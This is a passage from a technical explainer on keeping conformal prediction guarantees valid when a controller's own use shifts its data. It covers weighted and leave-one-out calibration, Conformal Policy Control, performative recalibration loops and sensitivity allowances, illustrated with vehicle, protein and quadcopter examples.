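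If the engineer raises the margin to 2.625, the controller then depends on the second set too, so a valid threshold for the new controller requires a third set. Any calibration set gives a valid bound only for a controller built without it.

A stop-or-go decision is an exception. Suppose the engineer lets the vehicle drive only if the second threshold is at most 2.4. If the vehicle always drove, its error would exceed the second threshold at most 10% of the time, so the chance that it drives and its error exceeds the margin can't be higher than 10%. But when it does drive, misses may be more common than that, because it drives only when the threshold is unusually low.

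Fannjiang and colleagues tested data splitting on the proteins that form the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They trained a neural network on about 7.5 million labelled sequences and used it to design new ones. In 500 trials, each with 10,000 separate calibration sequences, coverage stayed very close to the 90% target no matter how strongly the design favoured high predictions. But at the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designed sequences had infinite prediction sets. A separate calibration set removes the dependence, but it still contains little data from regions the original distribution rarely reached.

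### Leave-one-out weights

An engineer with too little data to split can put the dependence into the weights instead. Fannjiang and colleagues return to the shuffling argument, in which we see all n+1 transitions without knowing which is new. If transition i is the new one, then the other n were the calibration set, and the controller came from them. The weight therefore has to use that controller:

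wᵢ = p(xᵢ under the controller built from the other n transitions) / p(xᵢ under the behaviour controller)

The behaviour probabilities of all n+1 inputs and the probabilities of their outcomes don't depend on which transition is new, so they cancel. The probability that transition i is the new one is then wᵢ divided by the sum of the weights, and the weighted quantile works as before. Coverage is at least 1 − α for any n, provided every controller the data could have produced overlaps with the behaviour controller.

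Suppose there are two calibration transitions and one new one. The shield opens a gap to region B when both calibration errors are below 1, and the vehicle then spends half its steps in B. Otherwise it drives like the behaviour controller and spends 10% of its steps there. The shuffled set contains two transitions from A, with errors of 0.4 and 0.8, and one from B, with an error of 2. If the B transition is new, both calibration errors were below 1, so the gap was open and the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5. If either A transition is new, the calibration set included the error of 2, so the gap was shut and the weight is 1. The B transition is therefore new with probability 5/(5 + 1 + 1) = 5/7, or 71%. Ordinary weights for the open-gap controller would give 82%, because they assume the gap is open whichever transition is new.

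The new error now also affects the weights of the other transitions, because it belongs to the data sets that would have produced the other controllers. Each candidate outcome needs its own weights, so the engineer has to test a grid of candidates. If the controller relies on a model fitted to the same data, each candidate requires n+1 fits. In one of Fannjiang and colleagues' experiments, with 96 data points and 111 candidate values, that would be 10,767 fits. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and Gaussian process regression need only n+1 fits for the whole grid, here 97, because their predictions are linear in the candidate value.

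That experiment used brightness measurements for all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, so the researchers could check every design. Across 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence never exceeded 92.4%, against a target of 90%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But with little data and a strong preference for high predictions, many intervals spanned the entire range of brightness.

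### When ordinary weights are close enough

Ordinary weights use the controller built from the whole calibration set, while leave-one-out weights use controllers built from data sets that differ from it by one point. If swapping one point barely changes the controller, the two are nearly equal. In the protein experiments, they were closer when there was more data, stronger regularisation and a weaker preference for high predictions. Where they differed, ordinary weights tended to give larger sets, but no theorem guarantees that their errors always make the sets too large rather than too small.

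The problem is much easier when the controller uses the calibration data only to set a margin. With 99 calibration scores and one candidate score, there are 100 scores, and leaving out each one in turn gives 100 possible controllers. Each controller's margin is the 90th smallest of the remaining 99 scores, which is either the 90th or the 91st smallest of the 100. The 100 controllers therefore have only two different margins. If both margins lead to the same driving, ordinary weights are exact for that candidate.

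They fail when a small change in the margin has a large effect. In the earlier example, where the shield opens a gap if the threshold is below 0.97, the two margins fall on opposite sides of 0.97 for about 13% of sets of 100 scores and about 0.3% of sets of 10,000.

The exact weights still require the occupancies of both possible controllers, and neither has run. They also don't solve the circularity because, like a second calibration set, they give a valid bound on the errors of a controller that already uses some other margin.

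### Many rounds of feedback

An engineer who retunes a controller every week creates the multistep feedback covariate shift described earlier. In 2024, Prinster and colleagues proved that a valid weighted prediction set exists even here, and in fact for any data with a joint density f. The share of the total weight that belongs to point i is the probability that it came last, given the shuffled set:

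share of point i = (sum of f over all orderings with i last) / (sum of f over all orderings)

Under exchangeability, every ordering is equally likely, so each share is 1/(n+1). Under weighted exchangeability, the shares are the usual likelihood-ratio weights. On this view, such conditions make the shares feasible to compute rather than marking the limits of conformal prediction. Without them, the engineer needs to know the joint density f and evaluate it (n+1)! times, which is a 158-digit number for 99 calibration points.

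Multistep feedback covariate shift is more manageable. The density is the product of the probability of each input given the earlier data and the probability of each outcome given its input. The outcome factors have the same product in every order, so they cancel. The engineer can compute the input factors if a model generated the inputs by a known random rule. The first n points are independent draws from one distribution, so reordering them among themselves doesn't change the density. This leaves (n+1)(n+2)…(n+t) terms after t rounds, or about 11 billion with 99 initial points and five rounds.

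Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last d rounds. With d = 2, this cuts the number of terms from 11 billion to about 10,700. The theorem covers only the exact weights, so the evidence for the approximation comes from experiments.

In their first test, a ridge regression model started with 32 measured proteins, chose a new one to measure in each of five rounds, and added the result to its data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method with d = 2 kept coverage above the target in every round. Coverage fell below the target with unweighted intervals and with Fannjiang and colleagues' one-round weights. With a neural network, separate calibration data and ten rounds, d = 3 and d = 4 both kept coverage at the target and gave nearly the same results, so a longer memory added little. Some of the intervals were infinite.

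The second test was active learning, which selects the points whose labels are expected to be most informative. Here, selection favoured the points where a Gaussian process model's predictions were most uncertain. With d = 3, coverage stayed at the target over 70 rounds on every data set. Coverage fell below the target with unweighted intervals, one-round weights, and adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its thresholds after misses.

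### Chosen queries and a moving vehicle

In all these experiments, a model picks its next query from a list, and the previous query has no physical effect on which queries are available. A vehicle's controller chooses only an action, and the physics then determine the state from which it has to act next.

Each transition of a run ends in the state where the next one begins. If the states are continuous and never repeat exactly, the transitions join up only in their original order, so every other order in the sum over orderings has probability zero. The newest transition then gets all the weight, and its prediction set is infinite. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply here, because transitions that share a state don't have the kind of joint density it requires.

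Using complete rollouts as the data points would fix this if each rollout started from a fresh draw of the initial state. The initial distribution and the transition law K would then cancel, as they did for a fixed controller, leaving products of action probabilities. But the engineer would need these probabilities for every controller that a different ordering of the rollouts would have produced. The controllers would have to be random enough to overlap, and the products would be as unstable over long runs as before. Using single transitions from separate rollouts would avoid the long products, but the engineer would then need the occupancy of each of those hypothetical controllers. None of the experiments by Fannjiang and colleagues or Prinster and colleagues tests either version.

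### Capping the controller's change

The engineer could also leave the margin alone and limit the controller. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues start from a safe controller π₀, whose average loss is known to be within the user's limit α, and an optimised controller π_t that nobody has tested. They combine the two by capping the likelihood ratio at a number β:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_t(a | x), β π₀(a | x))

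A very small β gives the safe controller, and a very large one gives the optimised controller. The calibration data, which come from the safe controller, determine β. The engineer knows both controllers' action probabilities, so they can compute the ratio instead of estimating it.

Suppose the vehicle starts every trip from the same point and chooses once whether to drive in A or B. Its margin stays at 0.964, and the loss is 1 if the model's error exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise. The safe controller chooses B on 10% of trips and has a loss on 10% of all trips. The optimised controller chooses B on half of trips and has a loss on 36% of all trips. If the user accepts losses on 20% of trips, β can rise to about 1.7, at which point the vehicle chooses B on about a quarter of trips. If the limit is 10%, the safe controller already reaches it, so β cannot rise at all.

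With a finite sample, the method also gives the next trip a share of the weight and sets its loss to the largest possible value. For a typical set of 99 recorded trips, this lowers β to about 1.5 and the share of trips in B to 23%. The search starts at the smallest β and stops just before the estimated loss first exceeds α. Searching down from the largest β could end at a value that passes only because its loss happens to be underestimated.

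Even so, β depends on the calibration data. A sample with unusually few misses in B allows a larger β, so the selected controller's loss is likely to be higher than estimated. The theorem accounts for this with an extra term:

average loss ≤ α + max(α, M − α) × ε

M is the largest possible loss, and ε is a bound on the average relative change in β when one data point replaces another. If that change is 2%, a limit of 20% becomes 21.6%. The cap keeps the effect of changes in β small, because raising β by 2% changes the probability of any action by at most about 2%. This holds in any environment. A slightly larger safety margin, by contrast, might send the vehicle down a different road.

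The capped controller is easy to run. The vehicle draws an action from π_t, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π_t), and draws again if it rejects it. At β = 1.5, it accepts a proposal to enter B 30% of the time. The procedure is like a shield that makes random decisions. With continuous actions, however, it would reject every proposal from a deterministic planner, because the likelihood ratio π_t/π₀ is infinite.

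Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning with three data tables, including one about the kinematics of a robot arm, but the test did not involve operating an arm. They marked some records as forbidden and limited the rate of choosing them to 20%. The method stayed within the limit while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases further than without any limit. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Limiting this share to values somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best sequence found, probably because fewer evaluations went to invalid proposals.

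The theorem relies on the fixed distribution of situations mentioned earlier, which the one-choice trips have but a vehicle partway through a run does not. The cap limits how much the action probabilities change at each step, but even small changes can lead to very different states over many steps.

### From average loss to high probability

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, identify two gaps in Conformal Policy Control. Its theorem requires exact weights over all orderings, but the implementation treats the past data as draws from one mixture of the earlier controllers, and no result establishes how close this approximation is. The guarantee also covers only the average loss over calibration sets, so the controller chosen from any one set may well exceed the limit.

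Guo and colleagues compute the weights from a table with one row per controller, in the order the controllers ran, and one column per data point. Each entry is the probability that the row's controller would have taken the action recorded in the column's data point, given the situation recorded there. The last row is for the candidate controller, and the last column is for a hypothetical next data point. The Sinkhorn algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. Each entry in the last row then approximates the probability that its data point came last.

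The approximation is poor for very small samples. For the three transitions above, with the gap open, it gives the B transition a weight of 65%, while the exact sum over orderings gives 82%. The approximation improves quickly with more data. In a breast-cancer diagnosis task with 70 data points, the approximate and exact weights differed by 0.11% in total variation. The estimated rate of missed cancers was 2.6% instead of 2.4%.

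The table also uses the same sequence of controllers for every ordering of the data. Exact weights would require retraining the controllers for each ordering, which is the multistep version of leaving one out. The 82% above is again the ordinary weight, and the leave-one-out weight is 71%. Guo and colleagues computed the weights with retraining in a small test with five rounds of ten data points, and the approximate weights were within 0.13% of the exact ones. This suggests that skipping the retraining matters little when each data point has little influence on the controller.

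To deal with the selection of a controller, they look for a bound that holds for all candidates at once, since it then also holds for whichever one the data favour. The steps are:

1. Estimate each candidate's loss with the weights, counting the unseen next data point as the largest possible loss.
2. Multiply each data point's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, add up the results for each candidate, and record the largest sum.
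3. Repeat step 2 many times, and take the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded values as a safety allowance.
4. Accept any candidate whose estimated loss plus the allowance is at most α. If there is none, use a known safe controller.

As the number of rounds grows, the probability that the chosen controller's loss exceeds α in a given round falls to δ or below. Unlike the guarantee in Conformal Policy Control, this one holds only for large samples, and it needs stronger assumptions. The set of candidates must be finite and fixed. The set of actions must also be finite, and each controller must give every action some minimum probability. Situations must be independent draws from one distribution, and the successive controllers must converge to a single controller.

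Two of the four experiments by Guo and colleagues had feedback. One was the cancer task, with a 4% limit on missed cancers, and the other was a choice among six investments, with a 10% limit on picking the worst. Each had 500 runs and δ = 0.1. The high-probability method had the lowest loss in both and met its target for how often the limit should hold, but the extra caution lowered accuracy in the cancer task. The comparison with Conformal Policy Control is incomplete because the experiments used its rule for selecting a candidate but not its cap on the likelihood ratio.

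In a third experiment, a language model answered safety questions and could decline to answer. The researchers fixed the sequence of models in advance, so the shift did not depend on the data. They compared their weighted method with Learn then Test, which gives high-probability guarantees for independent draws from one distribution and ignores the shift. Learn then Test kept errors below the 10% limit when calibration began with 512 or 1,024 answers from the initial model. When it began with 4,096, errors exceeded the limit in later rounds because the old answers outweighed the new ones. The weighted method kept errors below the limit in all three cases.

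For a vehicle, the assumption that situations are independent fails within a run, as it does for Conformal Policy Control. The assumption that the controllers converge is also hard to justify in advance when each update changes the margin and possibly the route.

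## Does repeated recalibration under the deployed controller settle down?

Nobody can assume in advance that a sequence of retuned controllers will converge, but an engineer can try to make it converge. The obvious way is to stop correcting old data and keep collecting new data from the controller that is actually running:

1. Run the controller with its current threshold as the safety margin, and record a batch of rollouts.
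2. Compute a new threshold from the errors in those rollouts.
3. Put the new threshold into the controller and return to step 1.

Repeated recalibration under the deployed controller needs no likelihood ratios, works for deterministic planners, and collects data where the vehicle actually goes. The thresholds converge to a value with the right coverage if the controller reacts weakly to its own margin, but if it reacts strongly, the loop can swing indefinitely between too little coverage and too much.

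### One controller behind

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that every rollout in a round comes from the same controller, so the new threshold is valid for that controller. Step 3 then replaces the controller, so the threshold in use always describes the previous controller's errors.

Let T(q) be the threshold that an unlimited number of rollouts would give under a controller whose margin is q. That controller's errors stay within its own margin at least 90% of the time exactly when T(q) is at most q. If T(q) = q, recalibration changes nothing, and q is a fixed point. If T(q) is below q, the margin is also safe but wider than necessary. Plain recalibration then replaces q with T(q), which may be too small for the controller that uses it next.

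### The two-region vehicle with feedback

The model's error is again uniform between 0 and 1 in region A and between 0 and 3 in region B. Suppose a larger margin closes some routes through B, so that a controller with margin q spends a share 0.8 − 0.25q of its steps in B. The first margin is 0.964, the threshold from the behaviour controller's data. Each batch of rollouts is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

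With a margin of 0.964, the vehicle spends 56% of its steps in B, and coverage is 60.5%. Recalibration raises the margin to 2.46, which cuts the share in B to 18% and raises coverage to 96.7%. Most errors are now small errors from A, so the next recalibration lowers the margin to 1.37, which is too small because the vehicle then spends more time in B again. The margin keeps swinging around the fixed point, q = 2, where the vehicle spends 30% of its steps in B, and the swings shrink slowly. Coverage does not stay within one percentage point of 90% until the sixteenth deployment.

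If the share in B is 1 − 0.35q instead, the fixed point is still 2, but the loop never gets there.

| Deployment | Coverage, share 0.8 − 0.25q | Coverage, share 1 − 0.35q | Coverage, share 1 − 0.35q, averaged thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 98.4% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 54.3% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 81.3% | 54.3% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 98.3% | 90.0% |

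In the third column, the margin eventually alternates between 0.97 and 2.55. Even if it started at 2.01, it would fall into the same cycle within about thirty rounds. In the last column, the engineer sets each new margin halfway between the old margin and the new threshold, and the loop settles by the fourth deployment.

The slope of T at the fixed point explains the difference. With the gentler response, raising the margin by 0.1 lowers the next threshold by about 0.083, so each round reverses the error and removes about a sixth of it. With the steeper response, the next threshold falls by about 0.117, so the error grows each round.

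The size of the slope is the change in coverage at a given threshold per unit change in the controller's margin, divided by the density of errors at that threshold. In the gentler case, these are 0.083 per unit of margin and 0.1 per unit of error. Loops are therefore least stable when few errors lie near the threshold, because the quantile then has to move far to recover a small loss of coverage.

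### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop for predictive models in general. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. It calls a model performatively stable if the model has the lowest average loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

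Recalibration fits this framework because a quantile also minimises a loss. For a 90% target, the pinball loss is 0.9 times the amount by which a score exceeds the threshold, or 0.1 times the amount by which it falls short. The threshold that minimises the total loss over the scores is one of their order statistics. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* uses this fact to let robots compute thresholds jointly. A fixed point of recalibration is therefore a performatively stable threshold.

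A stable model can have a higher loss than a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss once the model's effect on the data is counted. Perdomo and colleagues give a coin-tossing example in which the two models differ. Similarly, a margin of 2 gives the two-region vehicle exactly 90% coverage, but its route could still be poor.

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem is that retraining converges to a unique stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε is how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the model, β is how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is how strongly the loss curves upwards. The distribution's movement is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not smooth, if it is not strongly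 convex, or if εβ/γ is 1 or more.

The theorem does not apply directly to conformal thresholds because the pinball loss has a kink, where its gradient jumps, and is straight on either side, where it has no curvature. Averaged over many scores, the loss does curve, and its curvature at the threshold equals the density of the scores there. A convergence proof for thresholds therefore needs a lower bound on that density, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume one when they analyse how sampling error affects convergence.

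### Where averaging helps and where it doesn't

Averaging can reduce overshoot. It sets the new margin to (1 − γ) times the old one plus γ times the new threshold, where γ is now a smoothing weight. If T slopes downwards with steepness s, the loop converges to the fixed point from nearby margins when γ is less than 2/(1 + s). This limit is 0.92 for the steeper vehicle.

When a larger margin causes larger errors, no smoothing weight makes the thresholds settle. In the earlier example, where the model has the sign of the steering effect wrong, recalibrating after each deployment would give thresholds of about 1.34, 2.73, 6.6 and 17.9, and they would keep growing. Smoothing only slows this growth, because every new threshold exceeds the current margin, so any weighted average of the two also exceeds it.

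There may also be no fixed point. Suppose a gap into B is open when the margin is below 2 and shut otherwise, and the vehicle spends 50% of its steps in B when the gap is open and 10% when it is shut. Recalibrating with the gap open gives a threshold of 2.4, which shuts it, and recalibrating again gives 0.964, which reopens it. Coverage then alternates between 64.3% and 98%. Perdomo and colleagues have a similar example, in which the best prediction is 0 when the current one is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier convergence results assume that small changes in a model cause only small changes in the data, and that retraining can quickly become unstable when the distribution jumps.

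An engineer who knew about the gap could keep the margin at 2.4, which covers 98% of errors even though it isn't a fixed point. Recalibration can't settle there because it always moves to the smallest margin that is exactly right for the latest errors, and no margin here stays exactly right once it is deployed.

### The loop among reacting vehicles

Binny and Dixit applied the loop to simulated vehicles that avoid one another. Each vehicle starts on a circle with a goal roughly opposite, so their paths tend to cross in the middle. A neural network predicts where the others will be over the next ten time steps, and a planner keeps the vehicle at a distance from the predicted positions. Each of the ten steps has its own threshold, computed from the largest error in each rollout.

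The convergence theorem assumes that the product of two sensitivity constants is below 1. The first bounds how far the distribution of trajectories moves, in Wasserstein distance, when the thresholds change by one unit. The second bounds how far the thresholds move when that distribution changes by one unit. Under this assumption, each round brings any two starting distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor, so they converge to a single distribution by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

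The constants can be worked out for the two-region vehicle. Moving a step from A to B raises its error by 1 on average, so at the gentler response the error distribution moves by 0.25 per unit of margin. At the fixed point, the threshold moves by 3.3 for each unit the error distribution moves. The product of these two rates is 0.83, the steepness found above.

Binny and Dixit argue that, under mild assumptions, the constant for the thresholds is at most 1. For this vehicle it is more than 3. An engineer who assumed it was 1 would get a product of 0.35 for the steeper response and expect convergence, but the loop alternates between 54% and 98%. The condition can also be too strict, because it has to hold everywhere. At a margin of 2.46, the gentler vehicle's product is about 2.2, yet its loop settles.

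The argument for the controller's constant relies on planning problems with a strongly convex cost and constraints that vary smoothly, without abrupt switching. Collision avoidance often involves such switching. For example, a slightly wider margin can make it better to pass another car on the left than on the right, which abruptly changes the whole trajectory.

The algorithm starts with thresholds of zero and uses smoothing weights of 0.8 or 0.9, so each new margin is mostly the new threshold. It stops when the margins have nearly stopped changing, but the paper gives two versions of this test. The text compares successive smoothed margins, while the algorithm listing compares the new unsmoothed thresholds with the margins in use. The listing's version is better, because a small smoothing weight keeps successive margins similar even when they are far from a fixed point. With a weight of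 0.2, for example, a change of 0.1 in the margin means that the margin in use and the new threshold differ by 0.5.

For a fair comparison, one-off calibration got 1,000 rollouts at once, while the iterative method got 250 in each of four rounds. A variant also retrained the prediction network in every round. These are the shares of misses, cases in which a vehicle left its predicted region, over 200 test runs per round:

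| Round | Two vehicles, 15% target | Three vehicles, 10% target | Three vehicles with retraining, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 40.9% | 71.25% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 9.78% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 12.25% | 11.9% | 12.25% |
| 4 | 12.35% | 11.03% | 7.1% |

In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used the thresholds. The initial data came from a planner with no margin, which collided in over 40% of runs. Those close encounters produced large prediction errors and therefore large thresholds. The vehicle using them then kept so far away that the other had little to react to, and the miss rate was only 0.3%. One-off calibration stopped there. It had no collisions, but some runs ended in deadlock, and the vehicle reached its goal safely in 90.5% of runs. The iterative method went on to smaller margins, halved the average detour and raised the success rate to 96.5%, with one collision in 200 runs.

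In the three-vehicle experiment, every vehicle used the thresholds, and one-off calibration failed in the other direction, with a 40.4% miss rate. Presumably vehicles are harder to predict when they are all avoiding one another. In both experiments, one-off calibration with 1,000 rollouts did no better than the iterative method did with its first 250.

The iterative method reduced misses to 11.03%, slightly above the target but within the noise of 200 test runs. It did not improve the success rate, which was 87.5% against 88.5% for one-off calibration, and its vehicles took longer detours. With retraining, misses fell to 7.1% and success rose to 97%, which suggests that the predictor caused much of the remaining problem. The convergence theorem assumes a fixed predictor, so it doesn't cover the retrained version.

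Without retraining, the three-vehicle loop met its stopping rule at round four, but the thresholds began to move again when Binny and Dixit let it continue. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable. They tried smoothing weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and saw oscillation past the stopping point, most strongly with the larger weights. For a single threshold, a weight of 0.2 would stop any overshoot unless the steepness of T exceeded 9. Sampling noise from batches of 250 rollouts could also have caused the oscillation, and the experiment doesn't separate noise from instability.

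An unstable fixed point is still usable if the engineer stops recalibrating there. The steeper two-region vehicle has about 90% coverage at a margin of 2.01 and keeps it if nobody recalibrates. Passing a stopping rule is weak evidence that the controller is at such a point, because two noisy thresholds can agree by chance. The engineer can check the coverage by freezing the controller and running it 250 more times. If its errors exceed its margin in 16 or fewer of those runs, the true miss rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. This test needs no contraction condition, because all 250 runs come from the controller that will stay in use.

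### Sampling error

Binny and Dixit's theorem assumes that each distribution is known exactly. Real thresholds are estimated from finite batches, and the error in each threshold changes the next controller and thus the next batch. Perdomo and colleagues allow only half as much sensitivity in their finite-sample version, and they prove convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the stable point.

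Feedback can amplify the noise. With a fixed controller and 250 scores, coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points around a 90% target. In the gentler two-region loop with 250 independent scores per round, a linear approximation gives a standard deviation of roughly six points, however long the loop runs. Noise in the threshold carries over from round to round, and a margin that is too small also sends the vehicle into B more often. Averaging the old and new thresholds equally reduces the standard deviation to below two points, so smoothing helps even in a loop that would converge without it.

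### Sensitivity constants that nobody has measured

Binny and Dixit did not estimate either of their constants, so their two simulations show how the loop behaved but not whether the theorem's condition held. An engineer could try to measure the steepness of T directly by running the controller at two margins and comparing the resulting thresholds. For the two-region vehicle, with margins 0.5 apart and 250 scores from each, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is too large to distinguish a steepness of 0.83, where recalibration converges, from 1.17, where it doesn't. With 10,000 scores at each margin, the standard deviation would be below 0.1, but the estimate would apply only to the range between those two margins.

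### Safety before convergence

A theorem about the limit of repeated recalibration does not guarantee safety in the rounds before it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same distinction, saying that this kind of iterative calibration gives convergence under a contraction condition, not coverage after each update. In the two-vehicle experiment, no runs had collisions in the first round but 6.5% did in the second, which is tolerable in a simulator but not in a road test.

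Starting with a very large margin does not solve the problem. At a margin of 3, the gentler two-region vehicle has 100% coverage and spends only 5% of its steps in B. Recalibration then cuts the margin to 0.93, and coverage falls to 58% in the next deployment.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they tested plain recalibration in their 2025 car-and-pedestrian simulation. Their predictor deliberately ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. They started from the largest allowed margin and ran 1,000 rollouts per round with a 90% coverage target. Coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had stabilised. Under plain recalibration, coverage did not collapse in their simulation of a quadcopter flying among five others. The other quadcopters had learned to fly among aircraft that all avoid collisions, so changing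 one aircraft's margin barely altered their behaviour.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, also start from a safe threshold, but they loosen it only as far as they can justify before each deployment, allowing for both sampling error and the reaction to the new threshold. The allowance for the reaction requires a bound on the same kind of sensitivity. They say its value is typically unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the problem.

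## Can coverage hold at every controller update?

Coverage can hold at every update if the engineer knows how much the errors can grow when the controller changes, and adds that amount to the margin before deploying the new controller. The amount depends on a sensitivity constant that engineers rarely know. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proposed this addition in November 2025 and presented it at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026. Neither plain recalibration nor Binny and Dixit's smoothed version includes it.

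### An allowance for the update

In their setting, a car plans a route around a pedestrian whose path it forecasts. A run's score is the largest distance, at any step, between the pedestrian's forecast and actual positions. The margin is the radius of a tube around the forecast, and the car stays clear of the whole tube. An update goes like this:

1. Run the current plan many times and compute a threshold q from the errors.
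2. Pick a new margin and work out the plan that goes with it.
3. Bound how far the pedestrian's path could move because the plan has changed.
4. Deploy the new plan only if its margin is at least q plus that distance.

The distance in step 3 is β times the largest change in the car's controls at any step, where β is a sensitivity constant for the dynamics.

This works because we can compare the same future run under both plans, with the same starting state and the same pedestrian intentions. Under the old plan, the error is at most q with probability at least 90%. Switching to the new plan leaves the forecast unchanged and moves the pedestrian's path by at most the distance in step 3, so whenever the old error is at most q, the new error is at most q plus that distance. The larger bound therefore has at least 90% coverage under the new plan.

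This argument still works when the calibration data determine the new plan, where ordinary likelihood-ratio weights failed, because the future run's starting state and intentions are independent of the calibration data and β covers every pair of plans, including whichever pair the data lead to. The method also suits deterministic planners, since steering a tenth of a degree further left makes the likelihood ratio infinite but barely changes the pedestrian's path.

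### Solving for the new margin

Step 4 is circular because the allowance depends on the new plan and the new plan depends on the new margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer two ways to solve it. The first treats the planner as a black box. It tries candidate margins, solves the planning problem for each, and keeps the smallest margin that passes the test.

The second assumes that the plan's controls change by at most L for each unit of change in the margin. Multiplying L by β gives the gain κ, which bounds how much any error can change per unit of margin. If r is the old margin and r′ the new one, the test becomes

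r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|

When q is at most r, the margin can shrink, so |r′ − r| is r − r′. Collecting the r′ terms gives (1 + κ)r′ ≥ q + κr. When q is larger than r, the margin has to grow, and the same step gives (1 − κ)r′ ≥ q − κr. The smallest margin that passes is therefore

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r

With κ = 0.2 and an old margin of 2, a new threshold of 1 gives a new margin of 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. Plain recalibration would set the margin to 1. The extra 0.17 is κ times the 0.83 change in the margin. If the new threshold is 2.2, the new margin is 1.8/0.8, or 2.25, because widening the margin also changes the plan and requires an allowance for that change.

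Widening requires a larger margin as κ approaches 1. With κ = 0.9, the same threshold of 2.2 would require a margin of 4. If κ is 1 or more, no wider margin can pass, since each unit added to the margin could add a unit or more to the errors. Shrinking works for any κ, but more slowly.

### The two-region vehicle again

For the two-region vehicle that spends a share 0.8 − 0.25r of its steps in region B, plain recalibration from a margin of 3 cut coverage to 58% at the next deployment. The 90% threshold of this vehicle never moves by more than 3.33 per unit of margin, so κ = 3.33 is large enough. With unlimited data, the shrinking formula then gives:

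| Deployment | Margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.52 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| 4 | 2.12 | 92.1% |
| 5 | 2.07 | 91.2% |

The margin approaches the fixed point of 2 from above, and coverage never drops below 90%.

The paper's condition bounds the change in every run. The vehicle doesn't meet that condition, because a tiny change in the margin can move a step from A to B and triple its error. But coverage depends only on the threshold, so this example needs only a weaker condition, a bound on how fast the threshold can move. An engineer who knew that bound would already know a great deal about how the vehicle behaves at margins it has never used.

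The guarantee fails if κ is wrong. In the earlier example where recalibration never settles, a gap into B opens when the margin falls below 2. The threshold then jumps from 0.964 to 2.4, so no κ is large enough. An engineer who assumed κ = 1 and started from a margin of 2.5 would reduce the margin to 1.73, which would open the gap and lower coverage to 79%.

### What each guarantee needs

Coverage after an update requires a valid sensitivity bound and a batch of independent runs under the current controller, but it doesn't require κ to be small or the margins to converge. Safety also requires the planner to find a plan that avoids the whole tube.

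No earlier runs can show that the first controller is safe, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that its starting margin is already safe. They suggest picking a margin large enough for any plan the car might choose. Later updates do not rely on this assumption because each one uses a fresh threshold.

The closed form requires κ to be below 1 only when the margin has to grow, but proven convergence requires κ to be below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, which the proof treats separately, the distance from the fixed point after each update is at most 2κ/(1 + κ) times the old distance when the margin shrinks, and at most 2κ/(1 − κ) times the old distance when it grows. The theorem applies the second factor at every step, and that factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. Even with κ below 1/3, the margin only gets close to the fixed point unless the batches grow, because each threshold has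 some sampling error.

The limit of 1/3 is stricter than necessary, because with exact thresholds the two formulas converge for every κ below 1. A margin above the fixed point never drops below it, and its distance from the fixed point shrinks at each update by the first factor or better. A margin below the fixed point reaches or passes it in one update, then comes down in the same way.

### The car and the pedestrian

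Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the allowance in the car-and-pedestrian simulation where plain recalibration had lost almost all coverage in the early rounds. They again used 1,000 rollouts per episode and a 90% target. Each run lasts 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the car must stay at least 0.8 units from the pedestrian. The forecast assumes a constant walking speed and leaves out the pedestrian's reaction to the car, which is stronger when the car is close.

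With the allowance, the margin came down and settled near 0.78, the car's planning cost fell, and coverage held at the target throughout.

One-off calibration did even worse than plain recalibration. Its coverage fell to near zero and never recovered. Its margin was about 0.54, presumably because the threshold came from runs in which the pedestrian had little or no reason to react. A version that kept the sensitivity allowance but reused the first threshold in every episode also failed, because the allowance adjusts a threshold for one update and cannot replace new data. The allowance is proportional to the change in the margin, so it vanishes as the margin settles, and the car ends up driving with the original threshold.

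At episode 3, the black-box search gave a margin of about 0.80 and the closed form about 0.78. The closed form relies on a looser bound, so it should never give the smaller margin from the same starting point. The gap may be due to sampling noise, or the study's κ may have been too low.

### The quadcopters

In the quadcopter study, each episode used 200 calibration rollouts. The margin started at 8 m, fell to 3.82 m after one update and reached about 1 m by the fifth. The quadcopter's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. In another 100 rollouts per episode, coverage stayed above 90%.

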